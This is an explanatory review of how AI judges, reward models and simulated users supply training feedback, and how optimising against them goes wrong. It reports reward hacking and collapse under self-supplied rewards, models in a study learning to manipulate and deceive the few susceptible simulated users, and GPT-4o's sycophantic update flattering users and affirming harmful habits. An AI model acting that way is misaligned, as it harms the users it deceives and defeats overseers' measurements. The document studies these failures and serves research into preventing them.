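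These experiments showed that AI labels could match or beat the human labels a company would ordinarily buy. They did not compare AI labels with careful expert judgements, and they covered only tasks that crowdworkers could assess by reading a short text.

### When an AI judge may beat a hurried person

Agreement of 78 per cent looks less poor beside how often people agree with each other. The researchers on the earlier project to summarise Reddit posts agreed with one another on about 73 per cent of comparisons. Suppose every pair has a right answer, and two people each find it with probability a and make independent mistakes. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

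a² + (1 − a)² = 0.73

This gives an a of about 0.84. A judge who is right with probability j, and whose mistakes are also independent, agrees with one such person at a rate of

0.84j + 0.16(1 − j)

If the AI judge agrees with the human labels 78 per cent of the time, its accuracy, j, is about 0.91. It would then be more accurate than the people who gave those labels, since even a perfect judge would agree with them only 84 per cent of the time.

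The calculation fails if the AI judge and the people share a weakness, such as favoring confident prose. They would then agree on some wrong answers, and j would be lower than calculated. The calculation also assumes that there is a right answer, which was doubtful in the psychiatrists' case.

AI judges have their clearest advantage over people when the answer is in a long document that people have too little time to read. An AI judge can process all 5,000 tokens of a story for every question, and it applies the same instructions to the last pair of answers as to the first. People have the advantage when the question is how an answer affected them, because their own reactions are the standard an AI judge has to match.

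For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play customers in 165 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles flight bookings and shop orders. The customers and several language models then rated the same conversations. GPT-5.1's ratings of how human the agent seemed were higher than the customers' by 55 per cent of the scale. It also overestimated how willing they would be to use the agent again, but rated task success slightly lower than they did.

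A judge that overrates every answer by the same amount does no harm to training on comparisons, but its ratings would mislead a developer who used them to decide when a policy was good enough to release. The reported averages do not show how often GPT-5.1 would rank two conversations in the wrong order, and a policy would learn from those errors.

The same study also tested a judge that is not a language model, τ-bench's own program, which passes a conversation if the final database matches the expected one. The human customers judged 71 per cent of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and 67 per cent of those that passed, so the program's result barely predicted the customer's judgement. Neither is a perfect standard, because customers cannot see the database and later audits have found faults in some of the benchmark's tasks.

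### Position, length and style

Other biases do change which answer wins. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues measured several in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2023). GPT-4 agreed with people on 85 per cent of the comparisons that had a clear winner, while people agreed with each other on 81 per cent. But when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, GPT-4 reached the same verdict only 65 per cent of the time. They also lengthened answers by adding reworded copies of list items. Two weaker judges wrongly preferred the longer answers in 91 per cent of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 9 per cent. GPT-4 also seemed to favour its own answers, though the researchers had too little data to be sure.

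These models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current judges, but some biases are still easier to remove than others. A developer can cancel a preference for the first answer by asking for each comparison in both orders and averaging the results. A preference for length needs a statistical correction that separates padding from useful detail. A judge's preference for its own style is harder to correct, because a policy from the same model family may share that style from the start. Swapping the order of the answers doesn't remove this preference, and developers need human labels on the same pairs to measure how much of it is deserved.

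### Benchmark scores and trained policies

Developers often choose a reward model or AI judge by its accuracy on a benchmark of pairs with known answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that this accuracy closely tracked how well a reward model could pick the best of several finished answers. It was less predictive of the results of policy training, where a high-scoring reward model could still do badly if it and the policy came from different base models.

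One reason is that accuracy measures only whether the better answer gets the higher score, not how much higher. Razin, Wang and colleagues proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy very slowly if it gives the policy's answers nearly equal scores.

A judge that ranks every answer correctly can still produce a worse policy than one that makes mistakes, if the gaps between its scores are too small. Suppose a policy is equally likely to give three answers with true rewards of 0, 0.9 and 1. Judge A scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, which is the right order. Judge B scores them 0, 2 and 1, so it gets one of the three pairs wrong. With a KL penalty of weight 1, the best policy under A's scores hardly differs from the original and gets an average true reward of 0.64. The best policy under B's scores gives the answer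 worth 0 only 9 per cent of the time and averages 0.84. A developer could improve A's result by reducing the penalty, but couldn't tell from A's perfect accuracy that this was necessary.

In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, the simulated judge matched people about as well as another person would, so it would have done well on a benchmark of human verdicts. Yet the policy trained on it gained approval but hardly improved at programming.

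### Simulated labellers

A judge meant to imitate people can also be too consistent. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), Dubois, Li and colleagues built a simulator so that researchers could compare training methods without paying crowdworkers. It combined 13 simulated labellers based on different language models and prompts. These agreed with the majority of human labellers on about 65 per cent of pairs, compared with about 66 per cent for a single person judged against the majority of the others. When the simulator supplied training labels, it reversed a quarter of its choices at random.

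As a more demanding test, the researchers trained policies by several methods, with simulated feedback and separately with human feedback. The rankings of the methods under the two kinds of feedback had a correlation of 0.98. Policies trained on human labels improved and then got worse. The noisy simulator reproduced this overoptimisation, but a single GPT-4 judge without the added noise did not. A developer who had tested a method only with that judge would have missed the problem.

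### Simulated users

A simulated user has more to decide than a labeller, because it has to choose when to speak and what to ask for. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) used simulated users to test a system that turns people's corrections of an AI agent into lasting rules. They checked the simulation against records of five AI researchers' conversations with agents, using 357 points where the researcher had corrected the agent and 433 similar points where the researcher had not.

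The simulated user made a correction at 95.3 per cent of the points where the researcher had made one, and made none at 94.0 per cent of the other points. It was much worse at identifying the reason for a correction, and recovered the researcher's preference in only 66.8 per cent of cases. It would therefore fail to teach the agent what the researcher wanted it to learn at about a third of the points where the researcher made a correction.

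The test also contained far more corrections than ordinary use might. Suppose a real user corrects the agent at one point in 20. Over 100 points, the simulated user, with the same accuracy as in the test, would make about five justified corrections and about six where the real user would have said nothing. More than half of its corrections would be unwarranted.

In the main experiments, Zhou, Guo and colleagues tested *TellOnce* on simulated users with written profiles and found that it reduced violations of the users' preferences. However, the same model, GPT-6 Luna, played the users, learned the rules, checked the agent's work and scored the violations. If it misread a preference the same way in each role, the score would not show the mistake.

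An agent's success rate with simulated users can also be a misleading measure of how well it works. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked people in four countries to complete shopping tasks from τ-bench with GPT-4o as the agent. They chose 18 tasks, three at each of six success rates with simulated users, from 0 to 100 per cent. The agent succeeded with 30.8 per cent of American participants on the tasks where it always failed with simulated users, and with 39.0 per cent on those where it succeeded 60 per cent of the time in simulation.

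Chance probably explains part of the first gap. The researchers sorted the tasks by running each one five times with a simulated user, and a task with a true success rate of 20 per cent fails all five runs about a third of the time. This would make some tasks look harder than they were.

This problem does not affect the differences between groups of people. The average success rate was 50 per cent in simulation, by design, and 50.6 per cent for speakers of Standard American English, but 39.4 per cent for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A developer who checked the simulator only against the first group would have seen a matching average and missed the 11-point gap for the second. Even for the first group, the simulated success rate was too high at some levels of difficulty and too low at others, which the average hid.

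Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that most general-purpose simulated users made the agent's job easier than people did. With GPT-5.2 as the agent, it completed 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulated users. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49 per cent of its messages were polite, compared with 15 per cent of people's, and 1 per cent were short, compared with 29 per cent of people's. An agent trained with such customers would get little practice with people who are brief or annoyed, or who leave out details.

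To summarise these differences, the researchers calculated an index from 0 to 100 that covers behaviour, ratings and task success. The best of 31 simulators scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably better simulators. In a small trial, the researchers told a model in its prompt how real customers behave. Some features became more realistic, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

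Training may work better than prompting. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to imitate people. An AI judge criticised each attempt in words, the model tried again using the criticism, and training reinforced the better attempts. On one test of user simulation the model scored 0.930, compared with 0.575 for the much more capable GPT-5.4. But it had trained on the same kind of task, with automatic scores as the reward, so it may not resemble people as closely on other tasks. Four other models trained specifically to simulate people scored between 47 and 67 on the index of Zhou, Sun and colleagues, below most of the general models.

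### Two judges with the same agreement rate

Suppose two judges compare pairs of answers from a starting policy, and each agrees with people on 90 per cent of the pairs. Judge R makes random mistakes on one pair in ten, whatever the answers are like. Judge L always picks the longer answer, which people also prefer in 90 per cent of the pairs because it covers more. In the rest, the longer answer is padded, and people prefer the concise one.

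On the padded pairs, R picks the concise answer 90 per cent of the time. In a sample of 100 labels on such pairs, the share favouring the concise answer will usually lie between 84 and 96 per cent, and in a sample of 10,000 between 89.4 and 90.6 per cent. More labels narrow the range, but both ranges are far above half, so a reward model fitted to either sample will score concise answers higher. R's random mistakes only reduce the gap between the scores of concise and padded answers.

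L always picks the padded answer over the concise one. Increasing the number of labels from 100 to 10,000 therefore only raises the probability the reward model assigns to the padded answer being better.

Collecting several labels on each pair also corrects most of R's mistakes but not L's. If R's mistakes are independent from one label to the next, a majority of five verdicts is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time, whereas L's five verdicts on a padded pair are all wrong. Repeated labels don't help with an AI judge that always gives the same answer to the same question.

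A policy trained on L's labels learns to pad its answers. If half of the later pairs compare a concise answer with a padded one, R still agrees with people on 90 per cent of pairs, but L's agreement falls to 50 per cent. L's original agreement rate depended on padding being rare in the starting policy's answers.

A developer could tell the judges apart before training by calculating agreement separately for pairs where people preferred the shorter answer. About 100 of every 1,000 human-labeled pairs would be of this kind, and R would agree with people on about 90 of them and L on none. This check takes little work, but it only finds a bias the developer has thought to look for.

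### What an agreement rate says about safety

Agreement of 90 per cent may be enough to raise the average reward if the judge's errors are random and unrelated to anything the policy can change. The agreement rate alone does not show whether either condition holds. Developers can check both by using expert review or full tests on a sample of the current policy's answers, with extra checks on those the judge scores highest.

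An agreement rate is even less useful for predicting whether an agent will avoid a forbidden action. If one action in 1,000 is forbidden, a judge that approves everything agrees with a perfect overseer 99.9 per cent of the time but prevents no forbidden actions. The relevant figure is the share of forbidden actions that the judge approves, and developers can measure it only if people agree on what is forbidden. The three psychiatrists disagreed on how an AI should state its limits, so someone would have to choose a standard before measuring how often a judge enforced it.

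## Long training against a fixed or self-supplied judge

An agreement rate describes a judge at one moment, on one policy's answers. To see what happens as training continues, researchers keep the judge fixed, optimise a policy against it and measure the true reward along the way. Doing this with people would take a huge number of comparisons, so most of these experiments use a large model instead.

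### A large model in place of the raters

Later work followed the design of Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They treated the score from the InstructGPT project's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels. Finally, they optimised against the smaller models and tracked the large model's score.

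They optimised by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers. The KL divergence of best-of-n from the starting policy is ln(n) − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. The gain in true reward over the starting policy followed one curve for each method:

best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

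reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β ln d)

The constant α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimisation lowers it. Gao and colleagues fit both to the data, separately for each method. They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then confirmed it on results up to n = 60,000. They chose the reinforcement learning formula after trying several forms, and it can't be right very close to the starting policy, because its slope there is infinite.

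With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the best-of-n gain is 0.9 at d = 1, peaks at 2.5 at d = 5, and falls back to zero at d = 10. Beyond that, the chosen answers are worse than the starting policy's. These values only illustrate the shape of the curve. Reaching d = 5 would mean choosing among about 200 billion answers, and the experiment stopped at about d = 3.2.

If α = 1 and β = 0.3 for reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at 3.1 when d is about 10.3 and falls to zero when d is about 28. In this formula, the gain always reaches zero at e (about 2.7) times the distance at which it peaks. Without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If both patterns continued, a run about 2.7 times as long as the best one would lose everything the policy had gained.

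Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than the other method to get the same improvement, so KL divergence can't be compared directly between the two. Their results looked much more alike when plotted against the small reward model's score, though reinforcement learning reached a higher true reward before that reward declined.

The design leaves out errors in the labels, because it treats the large model's preferences as the truth. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand from earlier work that learned to look as if it was grasping a ball. If the large model had judged that hand and wrongly scored it as grasping the ball, the experiment would have recorded a success.

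### Larger reward models and more labels

With 90,000 labels, larger reward models withstood more optimisation. Under reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the reward model's size, while β fell smoothly as the model grew. In the example above, even a small drop in β, from 0.3 to 0.25, moves the peak from d = 10.3 to d = 20.1 and raises the gain there from 3.1 to 5.0.

More labels also raised the true reward and reduced overoptimisation, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many labels helped substantially, while training on the same labels four times did not. The threshold may be specific to this set-up, since other experiments at OpenAI contradicted the finding that larger models need as many labels as smaller ones to improve much on chance.

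Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest true reward at almost the same KL divergence, although the researchers had expected the larger policy to find the reward model's mistakes sooner. The larger policy gained less because it performed better before training. Two sizes provide only weak evidence about the much larger policies that developers train now.

Later experiments found similar curves with other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined direct preference optimisation and similar methods, using GPT-4's verdicts as the true reward. The reinforcement learning formula, which contains a logarithm, fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. The best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so the data give no reason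 to prefer the logarithm. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline in win rates and may have made it worse. In 2026, Aouad and colleagues repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter judge and newer models, and linked how much optimisation is useful to the number of labels.

### Fresh labels in rounds

Gao and colleagues also used their formula to predict the effect of relabelling. Suppose a policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each round. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the gain is

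d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

In the example with β = 0.3 and d = 10.3, four rounds would raise the gain from 3.1 to 7.4. Under the formula, the gain has no upper limit as rounds are added. If each round stopped at its own peak, every new set of labels would add another 3.1, and the number of labels would grow in proportion to the distance covered. Gao and colleagues warned that the prediction must fail beyond some number of rounds, but did not test it.

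Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF on a policy with 410 million parameters. In each round, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model chose between them. They trained a new reward model, usually with 70 million parameters, on these choices, and then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They repeated most versions of the experiment with eight random seeds.

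In the first round, the true reward fell below zero once KL divergence passed about 200 nats. After four rounds of relabelling, policies restarted from the original policy kept a positive true reward at those divergences. The gains became small after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained in every version.

| Choice in each round | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which labels to use | All so far, a sample from every round, or only the newest | Using all was best, but the others also prevented the collapse |
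| Which reward model to use | The newest, an average of all, or the lowest score from any | Little difference at 70 million parameters; at 160 million, averaging and taking the lowest score came close to the results of using all labels |
| Where the policy starts | The original policy, a blend, or the latest policy | The original was most reliable, and the latest policy was worst |

The version that used only the newest labels shows that how recent the labels are matters, independently of how many there are. Its last reward model was trained on 1,000 labels, as many as the first, but avoided the first round's collapse. Adding the older labels improved the result further, as expected, since 1,000 labels is below the threshold that Gao and colleagues found.

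The policy's starting point in each round matters for long training runs. In the most reliable version, the policy went back to its original state at the start of each round, so the final policy had trained for only 6,000 steps, not 24,000. The version that continued from the latest policy is closest to the run that Gao and colleagues imagined. It overoptimised in the second round and did not recover, with an average true reward at or below zero in the third and fourth. By then its answers had become less varied, which left less for the new reward model to select from. Shorter rounds might have avoided this, because each round continued well past its best point.

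Average scores also showed only part of the problem. Wolf and colleagues put the scores from the small and large reward models on the same scale and compared their full distributions. In every round, the distributions moved apart again at high KL divergence, and they did so fastest in the first round.

The experiment used one comparison for every six training steps throughout, so it shows that relabelling helps, but not how rarely a developer could do it. Frequent relabelling does not guarantee stability either. The earlier online methods that Asghari and colleagues tested collected new choices after every small batch and still collapsed. The experiment was also small, with all four rounds taking about 35 hours on a single graphics processor, far less computation than a company uses to train a commercial model.

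### Penalties, early stopping and several reward models

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty did not raise the best true reward. At a given KL divergence, the true reward was about the same with or without the penalty. The penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, so it worked like stopping early. It also widened the gap between the small reward model's score and the true reward. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

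Early stopping can preserve the policy's peak performance, but the reward model's score does not show when the peak has passed. If people have to find it, early stopping also requires human labels. For example, a developer needs about 1,500 human comparisons at each of two checkpoints to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in win rate from 60 to 55 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The number of labels needed for monitoring therefore grows with the length of the run, even if the reward model never receives another label.

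Another approach is to train several reward models and give less weight to answers on which they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested this in a set-up like that of Gao and colleagues, with a large reward model as the ground truth. Optimising the lowest score any model gave, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement, nearly eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-n selection. In reinforcement learning, these methods reduced it, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it over the length of the runs. Averaging the scores helped less, which agrees with the results of Wolf and colleagues for their smaller reward models.

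Disagreement among reward models cannot reveal a bias that they all learned from the same raters. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues concluded that using ensembles of reward models reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it.

### A model that grades its own answers

The experiments so far take their labels from a judge outside the policy. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) instead let the policy judge itself, so that the judge could improve along with it. They first fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on a few thousand human-written examples. The model then wrote several answers to each new prompt and scored them against written criteria. They paired the best and worst answers to train the model with direct preference optimisation, then repeated the process with the improved model.

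After the model was trained for two rounds on its own judgements, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by another AI model, rose from about 10 to 20 per cent. It also became better at judging answers. But its answers more than doubled in length, and AI judges can favour longer answers, so part of the gain in win rate may not be real. Two rounds are also too few to show whether the improvement would continue. Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and a judge that adapt to each other may end up sharing blind spots.

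### The majority answer as the reward

Mathematics problems allow a cleaner test of self-supplied rewards, because researchers can hide the correct answers during training and use them only to evaluate the model. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model answer each problem 32 times. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched the most common one, and 0 otherwise. Each training step used 16 problems.

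At its peak, this training roughly doubled the starting model's accuracy on three sets of competition problems that it had not trained on. With two of the three training sets, the model did about as well as one trained on the correct answers. The third, DAPO, has 17,398 harder problems. There the model reached about 75 per cent of the final performance of a model trained on the correct answers, peaked after 400 to 600 steps, and then collapsed. At 16 problems per step, it had seen at most about 55 per cent of the problems when it peaked. On the easier MATH problems, the model collapsed after more than two passes through the data.

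The reward showed no sign of a problem before accuracy fell. At that point it jumped to its maximum, and KL divergence rose sharply. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every problem. This policy maximizes the reward, because 32 identical answers always agree. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports a similar case in which a model worked through a problem correctly and then gave "0" as its final answer to match the others.

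Thorough tuning of the training settings did not prevent collapse in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a newer model, with 1.7 billion parameters, on DAPO using five rewards that the model supplied itself. They varied the temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of answers per problem. At first, majority voting matched or beat training on correct answers. But performance eventually declined under nearly every setting, and the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

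The other four rewards measured the model's confidence in its own text. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, because each additional word lowers the total probability. Two that rewarded low uncertainty led to repetition, because repeated phrases are easy to predict. With self-certainty, which compares the model's predictions with a uniform guess over all possible next words, performance declined as slowly as it did with majority voting.

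### Why the majority wins even when it is wrong

He and colleagues show how majority voting strengthens whatever answer the model already prefers. Let p be the probability of the majority answer and β the weight of a KL penalty that keeps the policy near its current state. The policy that maximises the penalised reward gives the majority answer a probability of

p · exp(1/β) / (p · exp(1/β) + 1 − p)

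Suppose the model gives one wrong answer 40 per cent of the time, the right answer 35 per cent and various others 25 per cent. With β = 1, a full update raises the wrong answer to 64 per cent. Two more raise it to 83 and then 93 per cent, while the right answer falls to about 4 per cent. Real training takes smaller steps in the same direction. If the right answer had started at 40 per cent, the same process would have made the model more accurate. He et al. prove that the probability of the initial majority answer tends to 1 as long as it remains the majority and each update increases its probability. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for the model's most probable answer.

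*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how correct answers disappear in this way during training. Once the model almost never produces the right answer, sampling more answers and taking a vote is unlikely to recover it.

To see this process on individual problems, He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 problems for 100 passes, using one of the confidence rewards. The model's preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training made the model more confident without changing whether its preferred answer was right.

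This explains why a model might settle on a wrong answer to one problem, but not why it would give the same answer to every problem. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes that wider collapse to the problems all training the same network, so that an update on one can make an answer more likely on the others. The collapse was worse with more training problems and with starting models that gave more varied answers. Correcting the imbalance among final answers did not prevent another form of collective collapse in the network, and accuracy still fell.

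Training on some problems can also improve answers to others. When He and colleagues trained the model on each of six problems where the answer with the highest reward was usually wrong, it still learned to answer two other problems correctly, possibly because greater confidence helped on problems where its best guess was right. A high error rate in the labels therefore does not by itself show that training will make the model worse.

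### Conditions without a collapse

Some self-supplied rewards remained stable for as long as researchers ran them.

| Model and problems | Reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 30 test problems | Current majority answer | Accuracy levelled off without a collapse |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | Majority answer of the frozen starting model | Stable, with performance similar to the current majority's |
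| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, easiest third of DAPO | Current majority answer | No collapse in three passes |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | Current majority answer | Stable |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | Self-certainty | Collapse after about 200 steps |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, science questions | Current majority answer | A sharp rise in reward, then a decline in performance |

The first three rows come from Shafayat and colleagues. The last three come from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), which tested several combinations of model and subject. Every model except the mathematics specialist in the fourth and fifth rows failed under prolonged training with both kinds of reward.

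With only 30 problems, the model soon gave the same answer to each problem in all 32 samples. That left nothing to reinforce, so training effectively stopped. This makes the method fairly safe for improving answers to a small set of questions, but it gained only a little over a majority vote without training. He and colleagues also report that training on small sets did not collapse, even when the model's initial preferences were all wrong.

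Freezing the labels removes the incentive to give every problem the same answer, because the stored answers differ from problem to problem. Wrong labels stay wrong, but further training of the policy cannot change them. Reward models, by contrast, do better with fresh labels. New labels help if they add information from outside the policy, but new majority votes only record the answers the policy now gives most often.

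The researchers could select the easiest third of DAPO without correct answers by choosing the problems on which the starting model's answers agreed with each other most often. Training on this third led to performance on the test problems comparable to that from training on all of DAPO with correct answers. However, three passes through these problems took only about 1,100 steps, so a later collapse remains possible.

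Another option is to cross-check answers to a question against answers to a reworded version of it. In *Co-rewarding*, training this way stayed stable on two datasets where training with three simpler self-supplied rewards collapsed.

A developer can use a small number of problems with known answers to decide when to stop training. In experiments by Shafayat et al., accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set. Holding back 1 per cent of DAPO, or about 174 problems with known answers, was enough to find a stopping point close to the best one. Stopping there kept the benefits of the early phase but did not extend it. He et al. consider rewards from outside the model, such as a program's numerical check of a proposed integral, more promising for long training, and report early signs of steady improvement with them.

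Step counts from different experiments are hard to compare because the number of problems per step varies. The 400 to 600 steps before the peak in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment covered 6,400 to 9,600 problems, while the 1,000 steps in He and colleagues' most stable run covered about 70,000. The models and training settings also differed, so these figures do not give a general limit on how long a policy can train on its own answers. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), researchers had not settled when training without labels works as of October 2026, and some apparent gains in this field come from test problems the model had already seen or from rewards unrelated to correctness.

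### Approval from simulated users

A user's approval, unlike a checkable answer to a mathematics problem, may be the wrong target even when the reward measures it perfectly. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on approval from simulated users in settings such as therapy-like conversations and booking assistance. The models reliably learned manipulative or deceptive behaviour when it earned approval. In a therapy-like conversation, for instance, a model might encourage a harmful habit that the user wanted to hear defended.

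Even when only 2 per cent of the simulated users were susceptible to manipulation, the models also learned to recognise and target them, while behaving appropriately with the rest. This makes the behaviour hard to find by sampling. An auditor who read 50 random conversations would have a 36 per cent chance of seeing no susceptible user, and average ratings would reveal very little.

Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly missed the change. The researchers tried adding ordinary safety training and using AI judges to remove harmful conversations from the training data. Both helped in some settings but backfired in others, where the models sometimes learned subtler manipulation. An AI judge used as a filter becomes another fixed judge to optimise against, because the harmful conversations it fails to recognise stay in the training data.

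The experiment shows that a policy can learn to exploit a small group of users without anyone instructing it to, provided its conversations contain enough information to distinguish that group from other users. However, the users were language models, and the researchers decided which ones would be susceptible and what they would approve of. The results therefore do not show how many real people would reward such behaviour, or how quickly a deployed system would learn it from them.

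## What deployed systems show

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI had trained the update partly on the approval of real users. The company described what happened in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May.

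### A reward from users' thumbs

OpenAI trains its ChatGPT models to imitate good answers written by people or existing models, then applies reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These include whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written principles (the Model Spec), and whether users like them. The April update combined several changes to user feedback, memory and data freshness. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

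The new model generally did well in offline tests of its behaviour. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gave a small group of users the new version and compared their reactions with everyone else's, and the small group seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The company had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and it launched the update because of the positive signals from users.

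The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, contradicts part of this account. It reports that the team responsible for the model's tone did call the version too sycophantic, and that management released it anyway because users in the A/B test came back more often. In both accounts, the experts had doubts and the user data outweighed them.

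OpenAI's A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because it relied on similar evidence. The company's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Users who reward flattery during training will probably reward it in the test too.

### Five days in April

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites an example from Bloomberg in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and it wrote them.

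By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong with the model. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B results look good. It also said it would test for sycophancy before release, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. In training, it planned to weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily. OpenAI did not say in either post that it would stop training on thumbs ratings.

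### How much the thumbs explain

OpenAI established that the update made the model more sycophantic, that the update included the new thumbs reward, and that its tests missed the problem. Its account of the thumbs ratings' role is inference. Its "early assessment" was that changes which had each looked beneficial may have caused the problem in combination. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Neither post reports training the same update without the thumbs reward, which would have tested whether that reward contributed.

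Invented numbers illustrate how such a combination could work. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 1 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 30 per cent of the total, the honest answer still wins by 0.85 to 0.69. A second change that gives 30 per cent of the weight to another signal with those same scores would have the same effect on its own, so testing either change alone would miss the problem. With both changes, the flattering answer wins by 0.78 to 0.70.

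This failure arose because people's momentary approval differs from what they want over a longer period. The thumbs ratings came from people, so simulated feedback was not the cause. An AI judge applying the Model Spec, which discourages sycophancy, might have given the flattering answers lower scores.

### A reward that liked goblins

In a second case, an automatic scorer rather than users introduced the bias. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how the company's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose for the chatbot, accounted for 2.5 per cent of answers but 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per answer as in the rest of ChatGPT.

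One training reward was meant to encourage the Nerdy style. OpenAI compared answers to the same problems with and without creature words, and in 76.2 per cent of the datasets it checked, this reward tended to be higher for the answers with creature words. OpenAI does not say whether a reward model or an AI judge did the scoring.

Although the reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in answers outside it. According to OpenAI, reinforcement learning spread the habit, and later training on the model's own outputs strengthened it. The company retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training by then and showed the same habit, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its programming tool, to suppress mentions of goblins.

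This diagnosis rests on better evidence than the one for GPT-4o, because OpenAI compared the rewards given to different answers to the same problem. The bias was also easy to find once someone looked, since a program can count mentions of goblins. A slight preference for overconfident answers would be much harder to spot.

### What developers disclose about their feedback

Developers publish little about who or what judges their models' answers. OpenAI's posts on GPT-4o list what the rewards were supposed to measure, but not which ones came from people, AI judges or automatic tests, or how much each counted. The data and training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions "diverse datasets" and reinforcement learning, but does not say where the feedback came from. Its overview attributes part of the model's better behaviour to changes in grading, but does not describe them.

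Anthropic says it trained Claude Opus 4.7 on public internet data, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, then adjusted its behaviour to fit the values in Claude's constitution, a document of written principles. In the original Constitutional AI method, an AI judge applied such principles. In its description of Opus 4.7, Anthropic does not say how much of the work AI judges did and how much people did. Open models provide little evidence on this question because, as Lambert notes, no open model as of 2026 had been released with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect them.

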